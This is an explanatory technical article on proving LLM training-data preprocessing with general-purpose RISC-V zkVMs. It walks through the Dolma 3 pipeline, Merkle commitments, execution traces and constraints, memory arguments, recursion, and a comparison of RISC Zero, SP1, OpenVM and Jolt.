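# Proving Training-Data Preprocessing with General-Purpose zkVMs

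## What a proof of preprocessing would show

Most of the text used to train large language models comes from web pages copied by a crawler. Before training, developers run programs that strip out page layout, discard unwanted documents and duplicates, decide how much to take from each source, and convert the resulting text into numbers. This work, called preprocessing, largely determines what text a model is trained on. People outside the company usually know about it only from the developer's own description.

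A zkVM, or zero-knowledge virtual machine, could be used to check such a description. It runs an ordinary compiled program and produces the output and a short proof that the program ran correctly. Two widely used zkVMs, RISC Zero and SP1, run programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor instruction set. A developer could in principle run its preprocessing code in either one and give the proof to an auditor. But making the proof takes far more computation than running the program, and training corpora are very large.

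### From web crawl to training tokens

The Allen Institute for AI built the Dolma 3 dataset to train its open Olmo 3 language models. Dolma 3 is a convenient example because the institute published both the tools and the counts. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the data was processed from crawl to final mix.

The web part starts from 104 dumps of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, dating from mid-2013 to late 2024. A tool called Resiliparse extracts the readable text from the HTML, which gives 252.6 billion documents. A blocklist of web addresses then removes spam and adult sites, roughly 1% of the pool. Further rules drop documents that are too short, too long, full of symbols or highly repetitive, and cut boilerplate lines such as "items in cart". A fastText classifier, a small and fast text-sorting model, predicts the language of each document, and the pipeline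 keeps only English. After a last round of sentence-level rules, 38.8 billion documents remain, 84.6% fewer than were extracted.

Deduplication has three passes. The first computes a short fingerprint of each document's text and drops exact repeats, which make up 67% of the documents that survived filtering. The second uses MinHash, a technique that gives similar documents similar fingerprints, to find near-copies, such as the same article under two different page headers, and keeps the most recently crawled version. The third searches inside documents for repeated passages of 500 bytes or more and cuts the surplus copies, which removes 14% of the remaining text.

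The first pass covers the whole corpus. The second works separately within 32 pieces, or shards, of the corpus, and the third within 57, so a near-copy that lands in another shard can survive. A developer could truthfully write "we removed near-duplicates" without mentioning this gap, so a reader would need the code to find it.

Two steps remain before training. Tokenization splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, typically words or fragments of words, and replaces each piece with an integer. The deduplicated web text is 8.14 trillion tokens, at about four and a half bytes per token. Academic PDFs, code, mathematics and encyclopedias bring the pool to 9.31 trillion tokens.

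Mixing then decides how much of each source the model will see. Olmo 3 sorted the web text into 480 buckets by topic and quality, trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures, and fitted a regression to predict which mixture would work best. The resulting mixture cuts web pages from 8.14 to 4.51 trillion tokens and includes about three copies of the code in the Stack-Edu collection, which grows from 137 to 409 billion tokens. The best web text may appear up to seven times.

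The sizes along the way are as follows. The first five rows count web pages only.

| Stage | Documents | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion | |
| Filtering and language identification | 38.8 billion | |
| Exact deduplication | 12.8 billion | |
| Near-duplicate removal | 9.8 billion | |
| Repeated-passage removal | 9.7 billion | 36.5 trillion bytes |
| All sources pooled | 9.97 billion | 9.31 trillion tokens |
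| Final training mix | 3.87 billion | 5.93 trillion tokens |

Fewer than 4% of the extracted web documents reach the pool, so a developer's claims about its training data are mostly about what happened to the rest.

### Why an outsider might want more than a description

Anyone with enough computers can rerun much of the Dolma 3 pipeline. According to a footnote in *Olmo 3*, the released mixes are reconstructions of the data sampled during the training runs, which leaves a small gap. Most commercial developers release neither their data nor their code.

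Olmo 3 reports removing documents containing personal information from its academic PDFs. Two language models flagged documents, and a set of rules decided which to drop, removing 4.9% of the documents left at that point. A closed developer might claim to have done the same without describing a method or giving a figure. Its filter may have skipped part of the corpus, or an engineer may have run an old version with a bug or later merged an unfiltered batch back in. These mistakes can happen without bad faith, and an outsider would not see them.

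The usual remedies do not help much. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) points out that model cards and performance reports are the developer's own declarations. Audits rely on documents the developer supplies, which leaves room for selective reporting, and independent re-testing may be infeasible when the developer cannot share the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data, and concludes that for large models it cannot reliably confirm or refute this.

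### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, gives a 32-byte digest. The same input always gives the same digest, changing one letter gives an unrelated digest, and finding two different inputs with the same digest is infeasible in practice.

A developer who publishes the digest of a dataset therefore makes a commitment to that dataset and cannot substitute another later. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the two properties that cryptographers require of a commitment: it is binding, so nobody can open it to a different value later, and hiding, so it reveals nothing about the value. A plain digest is binding but not fully hiding, since anyone who guesses the input can hash the guess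 and compare the digests. Adding a secret random value to the input before hashing prevents this.

If a whole corpus is hashed at once, an auditor needs all the other documents to check a single one against the digest. A Merkle tree avoids this. For example, a corpus might contain four records: a travel advert A, a recipe B, a news report C, and D, a second copy of the recipe. H is the hash function, and "|" joins two strings end to end.

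```
hA = H(A)    hB = H(B)    hC = H(C)    hD = H(D)
hAB = H(hA | hB)          hCD = H(hC | hD)
root = H(hAB | hCD)
```

The last line is the Merkle root, which commits to all four records and their order. To show that the news report, C, is in the corpus, the developer gives the auditor C, hD and hAB. The auditor hashes C, then joins the result to hD and hashes the pair to get hCD. Joining hAB to hCD and hashing again should give the published root. If it does, C is in the corpus. The auditor never sees the advert or either copy of the recipe.

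An auditor needs two supporting digests for a corpus of four records, and one more each time the corpus doubles. For the 252.6 billion documents at the start of the Dolma 3 pipeline, the auditor would need 38 digests, which total a little over a kilobyte.

Showing that something is absent from a corpus is harder than showing that it is present. If the leaves of a Merkle tree are in arbitrary order, there is no short path that proves the corpus contains no page from a given site. Claims about filtering are mostly claims of absence, so an auditor needs evidence about the program that produced the corpus as well as about the corpus itself.

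### The claim itself

That evidence would be a succinct proof, a short piece of data that convinces a verifier that a computation produced the stated result and is quick to check compared with redoing the work. It is useful because it is sound, meaning that nobody can get a false statement accepted except with negligible probability. Akgül and colleagues report proofs of 4 to 6 megabytes for an entire fine-tuning run, which a verifier checks in under 200 milliseconds. A succinct proof need not hide its inputs, and many systems sold as zkVMs do not hide them by default, despite the "zero-knowledge" in the name. An auditor who may look at the data but cannot process all of it again does not need the inputs hidden.

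Put informally, the claim to prove is this: *this program, run on the data with this digest, gave the data with that digest.*

In the four-record example, the program could perform exact deduplication. It reads A, B, C and D, finds that hB equals hD, and writes out A, B and C. (Because three is an odd number, the parties must also agree on how to handle the unpaired record, such as by padding the tree with an empty one.) The auditor receives the input root, the output root, a digest that identifies the compiled program, and the proof. If someone later adds the second recipe back to the deduplicated corpus, the corpus's root will no longer match the output root in the proof.

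With a real filter, the auditor would read the source code, confirm that it drops every page on the declared blocklist, compile it and compare digests. A valid proof then rules out the skipped files, the outdated version and the late unfiltered batch, provided that the developer trains on the data that matches the output digest. The proof does not show that the blocklist was any good or that the input digest covers everything the developer collected.

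A pipeline with many steps needs a chain of such claims. In the design Balan and colleagues describe, each stage checks the previous stage's commitments, does its work, commits to its outputs, and proves that it did both correctly. They advise against a single proof for everything from data to model answers, partly because the design might need rework for each new data format or model. For Dolma 3, the output digest of exact deduplication would become the input digest of near-duplicate removal, and so on down to the final mix, where a proof of training could begin.

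### The step that existing proofs skip

Most existing proofs of training start from data that has already been preprocessed. *ZKBoost* (2026) is typical. It takes a dataset as given and proves that the training algorithm of XGBoost, a popular method built on decision trees, turned it into the model. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, sort 27 representative studies into training, testing and inference (running a finished model), with no category for preparing the data. Of the 17 proof-based papers that Scaramuzza and colleagues examine closely, two touch on data and preprocessing, and neither proves the cleaning of a text corpus. ezDPS proves signal denoising, normalization and feature extraction ahead of a classical classifier. ZKAudit proves training on a committed dataset and lets auditors query the hidden data.

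Work on the provenance of training data comes closer to answering the auditor's question, but it also leaves out the processing. In *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025), an authority such as a hospital puts its dataset in a tree and signs the root together with a short description. A model provider fine-tunes on the data and commits to the resulting change in the model's weights, ΔW. For each layer, the provider derives a pseudorandom vector v from a seed tied to the signed description, then computes the inner product ⟨ΔW, v⟩ by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results. The proof covers the signature and this arithmetic but not the training steps, so it takes only about 1.5 seconds for 32 layers on a laptop (a comparison elsewhere in the paper lists 122 seconds).

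ZKPROV assumes that the authority is honest, so any cleaning done before the signature has to be taken on trust. In the experiment, 800 medical questions are also formatted into training samples outside the proof. ZKPROV is better evidence that a provider holds an approved dataset than that the model was trained on it, because any change in weights has some inner product with v, including a change that came from training on other data. A provider with a validly signed dataset could apparently train on something else and still pass. The paper's formal soundness test doesn't cover this case, since it counts a proof as a forgery only if the proof uses a description the authority never signed.

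Akgül and colleagues' system uses Merkle commitments to tie data sources, licences and preprocessing to a manifest, so a developer cannot change the declaration afterwards without detection. However, a commitment to a description of the preprocessing does not prove that the described code ran.

Balan and colleagues explicitly identify this gap between raw data and the data that enters training. They divide it into two steps, selecting the documents to keep and transforming them into the form that training needs. In Dolma 3, filtering and deduplication select the documents, and tokenization transforms them. The nearest precedent they cite is work by Singh and others on proofs for filtering, sorting and joining tables, which are operations that a deduplication program also uses.

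A zkVM looks like a natural tool for proving preprocessing because it can run existing code with little change. *Generating Privacy-Preserving Personalized Advice with Zero-Knowledge Proofs and LLMs* (2025) gives this as a main reason for choosing one and names RISC Zero and SP1 as the practical options, but its application is personal advice from a chatbot. Two searches of the preprint literature in December 2026 found no zkVM proof of a language-model preprocessing pipeline, though they could have missed a demonstration on a company blog or in a code repository. The closest match was *PAC to the Future* (2026), which counts the RISC Zero cycles (roughly, processor instructions) needed to compute the random noise that protects privacy in small statistical analyses. One of its test cases uses samples of 50 data points with at most ten numbers each.

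## How a RISC-V zkVM proves that a program ran

A succinct proof of a computation once required a custom circuit for each program, a set of polynomial equations that hold only if every step is right. The designers of a zkVM instead write equations for a processor once, and these apply to any program compiled for that processor. *Projects That Shaped Modern zkVMs* (Besier and Wong, 2025) traces the approach to vnTinyRAM, a 2013 design with its own instruction set and a fixed limit on how many steps a program could take. RISC Zero was the first zkVM to use RISC-V, which ordinary compilers already supported.

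### Compiling and running the guest

The guest is the program whose execution the developer wants to prove. According to zkSecurity, a firm that audits cryptographic software, the first step is to compile the guest from Rust, C or C++ to the zkVM's instruction set. The digest of the compiled program is called the program identifier. The proof does not cover the compiler, so if the compiler mistranslates the source code, the zkVM will produce a valid proof for the mistranslated program. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) investigates this risk.

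As an example of reused code, *Embedded Blockchain Infrastructure Management (eBIM)* (2026) describes Zeth, which RISC Zero introduced in August 2023. Zeth takes existing Rust code for processing Ethereum blocks, compiles it to RISC-V and runs it inside the zkVM. A developer could do the same with a document filter.

The host, an untrusted program outside the proof, passes data to the guest, and an executor runs the guest one instruction at a time. This stage involves no cryptography, but it can be slow. *Pushing the limits of RISC-V emulation* (Shukla, 2026) describes a program that took about 100 milliseconds when compiled directly for a laptop and three or four seconds in the interpreter of OpenVM, another RISC-V zkVM. Extra machines can't speed up a single run, because the instructions have to run in order, but they do speed up the proving that follows.

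### Recording the trace

As the guest runs, the executor fills in the execution trace, a table with one row per cycle. Suppose a guest has counted three documents and finds one is a duplicate. It saves the count in memory, loads it back and subtracts one. RISC-V instructions work on registers, numbered storage slots inside the processor. Register x1 holds the memory address 1000, x2 holds the count, 3, and x3 holds 4,294,967,295, the 32-bit representation of −1.

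```
sw  x2, 0(x1)     store x2 at address 1000
lw  x4, 0(x1)     load the value at address 1000 into x4
add x5, x4, x3    put x4 + x3 into x5
```

The processor keeps only the lowest 32 bits of a sum, so adding 4,294,967,295 to 3 gives 2. The program counter in the trace is the address of the current instruction.

| Clock | Program counter | Instruction | First input | Second input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
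| 1 | 0 | sw | address 1000 | 3 | 3 in memory |
| 2 | 4 | lw | address 1000 | | 3 in x4 |
| 3 | 8 | add | 3 | 4,294,967,295 | 2 in x5 |

Real zkVMs spread this information over several tables. In RISC Zero and SP1, according to *ZK-Tracer* (2026), a central CPU table follows the flow of instructions while other tables handle arithmetic, memory and the program code. Takahashi, Jana and Yang (2026), in *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs*, use a similar three-instruction program to show how the tables fit together. Equations inside the CPU table link each row to the next: the clock goes up by 1, and the program counter goes up by 4, the length of an instruction in bytes. (Jumps have their own rule.)

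Lookups connect the tables. One lookup checks that each row's program counter, operation and operands match an entry in the program table, so the prover cannot insert an instruction that is not in the guest. Another checks that the numbers 3, 4,294,967,295 and 2 appear together as a row of the addition table, and every row of that table must satisfy the equations for addition.

### The equations for one addition

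Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, write the rule for an add instruction as follows, where rs1 and rs2 are the two inputs and rd is the result:

```
rd = rs1 + rs2   (mod 2^32)
```

Constraints use a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with arithmetic that wraps around at p. This is a problem because a 32-bit processor wraps around at 2^32. In many zkVMs, p is also too small to hold every 32-bit number. Several systems in Fractalyze's comparison table use a field called BabyBear, whose prime is 2^31 − 2^27 + 1, or 2,013,265,921. The second input in the example is more than twice that, so it doesn't fit in one field element.

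The usual solution is to split each number into four bytes and add them the way children add in columns, with a carry. Let a and b be the inputs, c the result and k the carries, with byte 0 the lowest:

```
a0 + b0      = c0 + 256·k0
a1 + b1 + k0 = c1 + 256·k1
a2 + b2 + k1 = c2 + 256·k2
a3 + b3 + k2 = c3 + 256·k3

k·(k − 1) = 0     for each of the four carries
```

The last line forces each carry to be 0 or 1, since no other number makes the product zero. In the example, a is (3, 0, 0, 0) and b is (255, 255, 255, 255). The lowest bytes add up to 258, which is 2 with a carry of 1. The other columns each add up to 256, which is 0 with a carry of 1. The result is (2, 0, 0, 0). The final carry, k3, is dropped, so the addition wraps around at 2^32.

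A dishonest prover could still satisfy the first equation by setting c0 to 258 and k0 to 0. The zkVM therefore needs a range check, which looks up every byte in a table of the numbers from 0 to 255. Wen and colleagues describe an OpenVM bug in which a missing range check meant that a prover could replace a constant in the program with a different one.

### A load that returns the wrong value

The addition is now correct for its inputs, but a dishonest prover could still change the inputs. If the load in row 2 returned 7 instead of 3, then x4 would contain 7, the sum would be 6, and every equation so far would still hold. To rule this out, a zkVM needs a memory argument, the part of the proof that shows each load returns the value last stored at the same address.

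The common method keeps a record for each address, made up of the address, its value and the clock time of its last use. Every access removes the old record and adds a new one. An initial record says that address 1000 held 0 at time 0, and a final step removes whatever record is left. The honest run gives the following:

| Event | Record removed | Record added |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | (1000, 0, 0) |
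| Store 3 at time 1 | (1000, 0, 0) | (1000, 3, 1) |
| Load 3 at time 2 | (1000, 3, 1) | (1000, 3, 2) |
| End | (1000, 3, 2) | |

The same three records appear in both columns. If the load returned 7, the prover would have to remove (1000, 7, 1), which nobody added, and (1000, 3, 1) would be left over.

A prover could also cheat by having the load remove (1000, 7, 2), the same record it adds. The two would cancel, the final step could remove (1000, 3, 1), and the columns would match again. To prevent this, the prover must also show that each access removes a record with an earlier clock time than that of the access.

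### Committing to the trace and answering random challenges

A trace with millions of rows is too long to send to the verifier, who would gain little from checking every row. Instead, the prover commits to the trace and then answers questions about it at random points. This works because a nonzero polynomial of degree d over a field is zero at no more than d points.

Take the clock column. The prover finds the polynomial f that passes through its values, so that f(1) is the first row's clock, f(2) the second's, and so on. For the honest values 1, 2, 3, this is f(x) = x. The rule that the clock goes up by 1 becomes a statement about another polynomial, C:

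```
C(x) = f(x + 1) − f(x) − 1 = 0    at x = 1 and x = 2
```

For the honest column, C is zero everywhere. If the prover skips a step and writes 1, 2, 4, then f(x) becomes (x² − x + 2)/2 and C(x) becomes x − 1. This is zero at only one point in the field, the first row, where the clock went up by 1. A verifier who picks a point at random will almost certainly detect the error, even though only one row out of three is wrong.

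With more complicated constraints, C is zero only at the rows where the rule applies, even if the prover is honest. The prover shows that C is zero at those rows by dividing it by a polynomial that is zero at exactly the same rows, here (x − 1)(x − 2). The division leaves no remainder only if C is zero at all of them, and the verifier tests the result at a random point.

The prover must commit to its polynomials before it learns the challenge point, because otherwise it could choose a false trace that happened to pass there. In a hash-based system, it evaluates each polynomial at several times as many points as the trace has rows, puts the values in a Merkle tree and gives the verifier the root. After receiving the challenge, it opens a few leaves and provides the digests needed to check them against the root. A further test, such as the FRI protocol that Wen and colleagues mention, shows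 that the values in the tree lie close to a polynomial of low degree.

Random challenges also settle the memory argument without a record-by-record comparison. After the prover has committed, the verifier picks two random numbers, β and γ. Following the formula in *ZK-Tracer*, each record turns into a fraction:

```
1 / (γ + address + β·value + β²·clock)
```

The prover adds up the fractions for all the records added and all the records removed, and the two totals must agree. When the load falsely returns 7, everything cancels except

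```
1 / (γ + 1000 + 3β + β²)  −  1 / (γ + 1000 + 7β + β²)
```

which is zero only if 3β = 7β, and so only if β = 0. The chance of that is one divided by the size of the field. Since a field with two billion elements would leave a determined cheat too good a chance over many attempts, systems with small primes draw their challenges from a larger field built on top of the small one.

So far, the verifier has sent its challenges live. A developer who publishes a proof for anyone to check cannot answer each verifier live, so the prover hashes its own commitments and uses the digest as the challenge. This is called the Fiat–Shamir transformation. Changing the trace changes the challenge, so the prover cannot fix its answer before the challenge is set. a16z crypto's *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs* warns that the security argument treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real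 hash function is, and calls the remaining risk an open question.

### Segments and recursion

The memory needed to hold a trace grows with the trace's length. Ethereum Foundation's *Towards a zkVM architecture whitepaper* (2026) describes the standard way to handle runs of up to a billion instructions, which is to cut the trace into segments, prove each one separately, and then combine the proofs. Besier and Wong list the benefits in RISC Zero: many machines can prove segments at the same time, a job can stop and resume, and the prover's memory needs stay fixed however long the guest runs.

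Each segment must start where the previous one ended, with the same program counter and the same contents in memory. If a cut fell between the store and the load in the example, one segment would add the record (1000, 3, 1) and another would remove it, so neither would balance alone. SP1, which is developed by the company Succinct, therefore proves memory consistency across segments as well as within them. It uses a multiset hash, a digest that does not depend on the order of the records, so the prover can compute it in pieces and combine them.

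The prover then uses recursion to combine the segment proofs into one. Checking a proof is a computation, so the prover can run the check and prove that it succeeded. Suppose one proof shows that a segment takes the machine from state A to state B, and another shows that the next segment takes it from B to C. A recursive proof shows that both checks passed and that the machine therefore got from A to C. The auditor needs only the final proof. The checking program must also be expressed as constraints. zkSecurity's *Audit of OpenVM 2.0* (2026) reports 39 constraint tables in OpenVM's recursive verifier.

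According to L2BEAT, a site that tracks blockchain scaling systems, SP1's segments have a size of about 2^22, or 4.2 million, and SP1 merges their proofs in batches of three or four. If that size is measured in instructions, a run of a billion instructions would produce about 239 segments, and merging in batches of four would reduce their proofs to 60, then 15, 4 and 1. RISC Zero joins proofs in pairs, according to L2BEAT, which would take eight rounds for the same number of segments, each with fewer proofs to process than the last. In benchmarks for *vApps* (2025), a framework for blockchain applications, recursion made proofs up to 230 times smaller.

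Both systems can also wrap the final proof in Groth16, an older type of proof that is very short and cheap to check on a blockchain. Groth16 needs a setup ceremony in which participants generate secret numbers and then destroy them. Anyone who had all the secrets could forge proofs. An auditor with an ordinary computer can avoid relying on the ceremony by checking the unwrapped proof.

A zkVM can also handle long runs without recursion. Nair, Thaler and Zhu (2025) show how to do this for Jolt, a zkVM built differently from RISC Zero and SP1, by running its prover in much less memory. They expect this to slow the prover only modestly, potentially by well under a factor of two. a16z crypto considers the security of systems without recursion somewhat better supported by theory, because some known attacks on Fiat–Shamir use circuits that resemble recursive ones.

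### Why one instruction costs so much

To prove the single add instruction in the example, the zkVM has to show that the instruction belongs to the program, that its two inputs are the values x4 and x3 held at that point, that the sum is correct, and that the result was written to x5. StarkWare's *Nexus x S-two* describes the same separation of checks in the Nexus zkVM, which has separate sets of constraints for decoding instructions, reading and writing registers, accessing memory and doing arithmetic.

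The arithmetic is a small part of the prover's work. In the simplified version above, it takes eight equations and four range checks on the result. Many designs treat registers like memory, so the two reads and one write add and remove six records in total. Each record needs its own fraction in the running totals, and each of the three accesses needs a comparison of clock times. That comparison requires more range checks, because a finite field has no built-in ordering. The prover must then commit to all these intermediate values by extending each column to a longer list and hashing it.

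Some instructions take more work to prove than addition. Fields have no operation for XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit, so a zkVM typically looks up the answer a byte or so at a time. Hash functions use XOR heavily, which is one reason zkVMs offer precompiles for them. For division, the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the constraints check that q times the divisor plus r gives the original number and that r is smaller than the divisor. Division by zero needs a separate rule, since RISC-V specifies a quotient of −1.

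The constraints also have to cover instructions that a given guest may never use. Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* lists 62 instructions: 41 for arithmetic and logic, 10 for control flow and 11 for memory. Wen and colleagues put a production zkVM's full constraint system at hundreds of thousands of polynomial equations. In the simplest design, with one wide table, every row would carry columns for all the instructions and switches to turn most of them off. SP1 avoids much of this waste by giving each type of operation its own table, according to *SP1 Lean*, a project to verify its constraints. Tables of different lengths used to need padding, but version 6 packs them together, a design that Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet* calls "pay only for what you use".

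Jolt replaces most of the equations for individual instructions with lookups into a table of precomputed answers. The table would have more than 2^128 entries, but it is so regular that the prover never has to write it out. According to *Jolt: SNARKs for Virtual Machines via Lookups*, by Arun, Setty and Thaler, the prover's main work in the original design was committing to about six 256-bit field elements per processor step.

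A custom circuit can skip most of this because its equations describe one fixed computation. It does not fetch or decode instructions, and values pass from one step to the next without going through registers. If the designer knows that a document count will stay below a billion, subtracting one from it is a single field operation.

### Hints

Developers can reduce the number of instructions to prove instead of the work of proving each one. Many answers are easier to check than to find. The host can therefore find an answer outside the proof, where computation takes little work, and give it to the guest as a hint, which the guest only has to check.

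Sorting is a good example, and it is useful in preprocessing because it puts identical digests next to each other. Sorting a million digests takes about 20 million comparisons. If the host sorts them and passes in the result, the guest needs just under a million comparisons to confirm that no digest is smaller than the one before it.

The guest also has to confirm that the sorted list contains the same items as the original. If the original is 30, 10, 20, the host supplies 10, 20, 30 along with each item's position in the original, which are 2, 3 and 1. The guest looks up each position, checks that the values match, and marks the position as used. If the host left out the 20 by supplying 10, 10, 30, the list would be in order, but the host would have to use position 2 twice. For a million items, this check adds a million lookups and a million marks, so the saving is still large but smaller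 than the comparison counts suggest.

The guest must treat every hint as possibly false, because the host belongs to the party making the claim. An incomplete check can let the host prove a false result. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports an incompletely checked hint in an OpenVM library that let a prover forge the result of a cryptographic test. The corpus also comes from the host, so the guest must compute the input digest itself.

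### Comparing current zkVMs

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), divides a zkVM into three layers and benchmarks representative zkVMs layer by layer. The instruction-set layer defines what each instruction does and so determines the structure of the trace. The virtual-machine layer runs the program and organizes the constraints into modules, and the proving layer turns the trace into a proof. For preprocessing, the instruction set limits how much data a guest can hold at once, and the proving layer largely determines speed, proof size and whether the inputs stay hidden.

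| | RISC Zero | SP1 | OpenVM | Jolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent release | 3.0.3 (October 2025) | 6.2.3 | 2.0 (July 2026) | Lattice Jolt (2026) |
| Word size | 32 bits | 64 bits | 32 bits in tested releases | 64 bits |
| Address limit | 4 GiB | far higher | 4 GiB if 32-bit | far higher |
| Proof system | hash-based | hash-based | hash-based | lattice-based or elliptic-curve |
| GPU proving | yes | yes | yes, open source | yes, on Apple hardware |
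| Hides inputs | yes | assume not | assume not | not yet |

A 32-bit machine can address at most 2^32 bytes, or 4 GiB, and the program itself takes up some of that. The 36.5 trillion bytes of deduplicated web text in Dolma 3 would fill that space about 8,500 times. Splitting the trace into segments does not enlarge the guest's address space. This limit matters little for a filter that reads one document at a time, but it makes deduplication harder, because deduplication has to compare documents with each other. A 64-bit guest could keep much larger tables in memory, though every access would still add to the proving work. Wen and colleagues tested OpenVM as a 32-bit machine, but version 2.0 may have a different word size.

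Jolt has changed the most in 2026. *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs*, from Jolt's developer a16z crypto, announces a version whose commitments rest on lattice problems, the same family of mathematical problems used in the new standards for quantum-resistant encryption. Earlier versions used elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. The change also let Jolt move from 256-bit to 128-bit field elements, which are much quicker to multiply. a16z crypto reports proofs under 100 kilobytes, compared with 200 to 600 kilobytes or more for other quantum-resistant zkVMs. It estimates that proving a computation now takes roughly 10,000 times as much computation as running it, down from millions of times as much four years earlier.

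Lattice Jolt needs about 200 bytes of prover memory per cycle, so a billion-cycle run would take about 200 gigabytes. A developer without a very large machine would have to split the corpus across many shorter runs. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *LayerZero Adds Hash-Based Proving to Jolt Pro* that LayerZero, which led the work on Jolt's lattice commitments, announced a hash-based prover on 29 November 2026. a16z crypto expects hash-based versions of Jolt to use more memory and produce larger proofs.

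OpenVM 2.0 may suit a developer who wants to inspect the whole system. *Releasing OpenVM 2.0 to Production* (Sun, 2026) says that all of OpenVM's code, including the GPU prover, is open source and that the system has passed an external audit. Its proofs are under 300 kilobytes, and a guest program can also verify proofs from custom circuits. SP1 is also under active development, and tamirhemo's *sp1-hypercube* package, which contains SP1's proof system, is at version 6.2.3. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* describes SP1 Hypercube running on a cluster of 16 GPUs.

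It is less clear whether RISC Zero is still being developed. L2BEAT records releases 2.3.2 and 3.0.3 on 2 October 2025, which fixed a critical vulnerability, and a search in December 2026 found no later release. On 2 November 2026, Ethereum Foundation's *Track Progress* listed OpenVM and two newer systems, LambdaVM and ZisK, as passing all 72 of its RISC-V tests. It did not list RISC Zero or SP1, but the tracker has conditions for entry, including open-source code, so a project's absence does not mean that it has been abandoned. RISC Zero still has the largest base of code to learn from. *Proving the Wrong Program* counted 1,314 projects that use it, compared with 1,003 for SP1 and 90 for Jolt, although SP1 led among projects in production, by 149 to 108.

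Microsoft Research introduced Magnetar on 15 October 2026 in *Proof-based general-purpose computing with Magnetar*, by Srinath Setty, a co-author of the original Jolt paper. Microsoft promises support for standard programming languages, large gains in speed, resistance to quantum computers and proofs that do not expose sensitive data. Before building a pipeline on it, a developer would want to know its word size, memory needs and licence, and to see it prove a computation the size of a deduplication job.

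Hiding the inputs takes extra work in any of these designs. The verifier sees a few values derived from the trace, and these can leak information unless the prover mixes in random numbers. Vac's *zkVM explorations* counts privacy among the criteria for calling something a zkVM. RISC Zero's proofs reveal only what the guest deliberately outputs and the fact that it ran correctly. a16z crypto says that zero knowledge for Lattice Jolt will come in a later paper. Succinct describes the goal of SP1's protocol as proving correctness, and Sun's announcement of OpenVM 2.0 does not mention hiding inputs, so a developer should assume that neither hides them unless the documentation for the exact version says otherwise. A proof that hides its inputs protects them only from the verifier. Whoever runs the prover sees everything, so a developer who rents proving capacity has to trust the provider with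 the corpus.

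## Stating the claim and committing to the data

Before porting any code, the developer has to turn the informal claim into an exact statement about four public values:

- **h**, the program identifier of the guest
- **c**, a digest of the configuration, meaning every setting and file the guest uses apart from the corpus
- **R_in**, the Merkle root of the input corpus
- **R_out**, the Merkle root of the output corpus

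Let P_h be the program that h identifies, H the hash function, and Root(D) the Merkle root of a corpus D. The claim is then:

```
There is a corpus D and a configuration k, known to the prover, with
    H(k) = c
    Root(D) = R_in
    Root(P_h(D, k)) = R_out
```

The claim must say that D is "known to the prover" because a proof that D merely exists would show very little. A root is 32 bytes long and a corpus can be any length, so an enormous number of corpora share each root. For almost any R_out, some corpus with root R_in probably preprocesses to data with root R_out, though nobody could find that corpus without breaking the hash function. Cryptographers therefore ask for a proof of knowledge, which only someone who holds such a corpus can produce.

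The corpus is a private input, so the guest must link it to the public values. It hashes the configuration to get c, hashes each document as it arrives to build R_in, applies the filter, hashes the surviving documents to build R_out, and outputs all three digests. The verifier supplies h separately.

Blockchain developers already use statements of this form. Base, a network built on Ethereum, runs an SP1 guest on ranges of blocks, and the guest's public values include an output root and a hash of the configuration.

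### What can stay private

The auditor needs the four digests and the proof. The developer can withhold the documents, the configuration and even the source code, but the auditor can conclude less with each one withheld. If the configuration is secret, for example, c shows that every part of the corpus was processed with the same settings, but not what those settings were.

The proof can also leak information. According to Succinct's *Security Model*, SP1's ordinary proofs are not zero-knowledge, but its Groth16 and PLONK wrappers are. (PLONK is another short proof type, which SP1 uses with a general-purpose setup ceremony instead of one specific to SP1.) RISC Zero's *Security Model*, in version 1.0, lists perfect zero knowledge as a goal but says the company has not written a mathematical proof of it. It also says that proofs reveal how long the program ran unless they go through the recursion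 step. For a filter, the running time would reveal roughly how much text the developer has.

Merkle paths also leak a little information. In the four-record example, an auditor who checks the news report C also receives hD, a plain digest, and can use it to test guesses about record D. The remedy is again to add a secret random value, or salt, to each leaf. Baird's *SP1 and zkVMs*, a guide for security auditors, recommends the same for any published hash of private data. The drawback is that outsiders can no longer look for their own work. Without salts, a newspaper could compute the leaf for one of its articles and search for it in a published list of leaves.

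### What one leaf holds

A leaf could be a document, a stored file containing thousands of documents, or a whole shard. Documents are the most useful choice, because the auditor can then inspect one document without seeing the others. They also add little computation. The deduplicated web text in Dolma 3 averages about 3,760 bytes per document, and SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, so hashing an average document takes 59 blocks and joining its digest into the tree takes about two more. Storage is a larger burden, because the digests of all 252.6 billion extracted documents would fill about 8 terabytes, and the complete tree twice that.

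Using files as leaves would let the developer reuse existing checksums. But developers often store text compressed, so the guest would have to decompress each file inside the proof, which takes extra cycles. Opening one document would also reveal the whole file.

Shards make more sense as units of proving, since a single guest run can hold only a limited amount of data. The developer can combine documents and shards by making documents the leaves of each shard's tree and shard roots the leaves of the corpus tree. Each run then proves one shard, and a small final guest assembles R_in and R_out from the shard roots. That guest must check that every shard appears exactly once, or the developer could skip a problematic shard or count a clean one twice.

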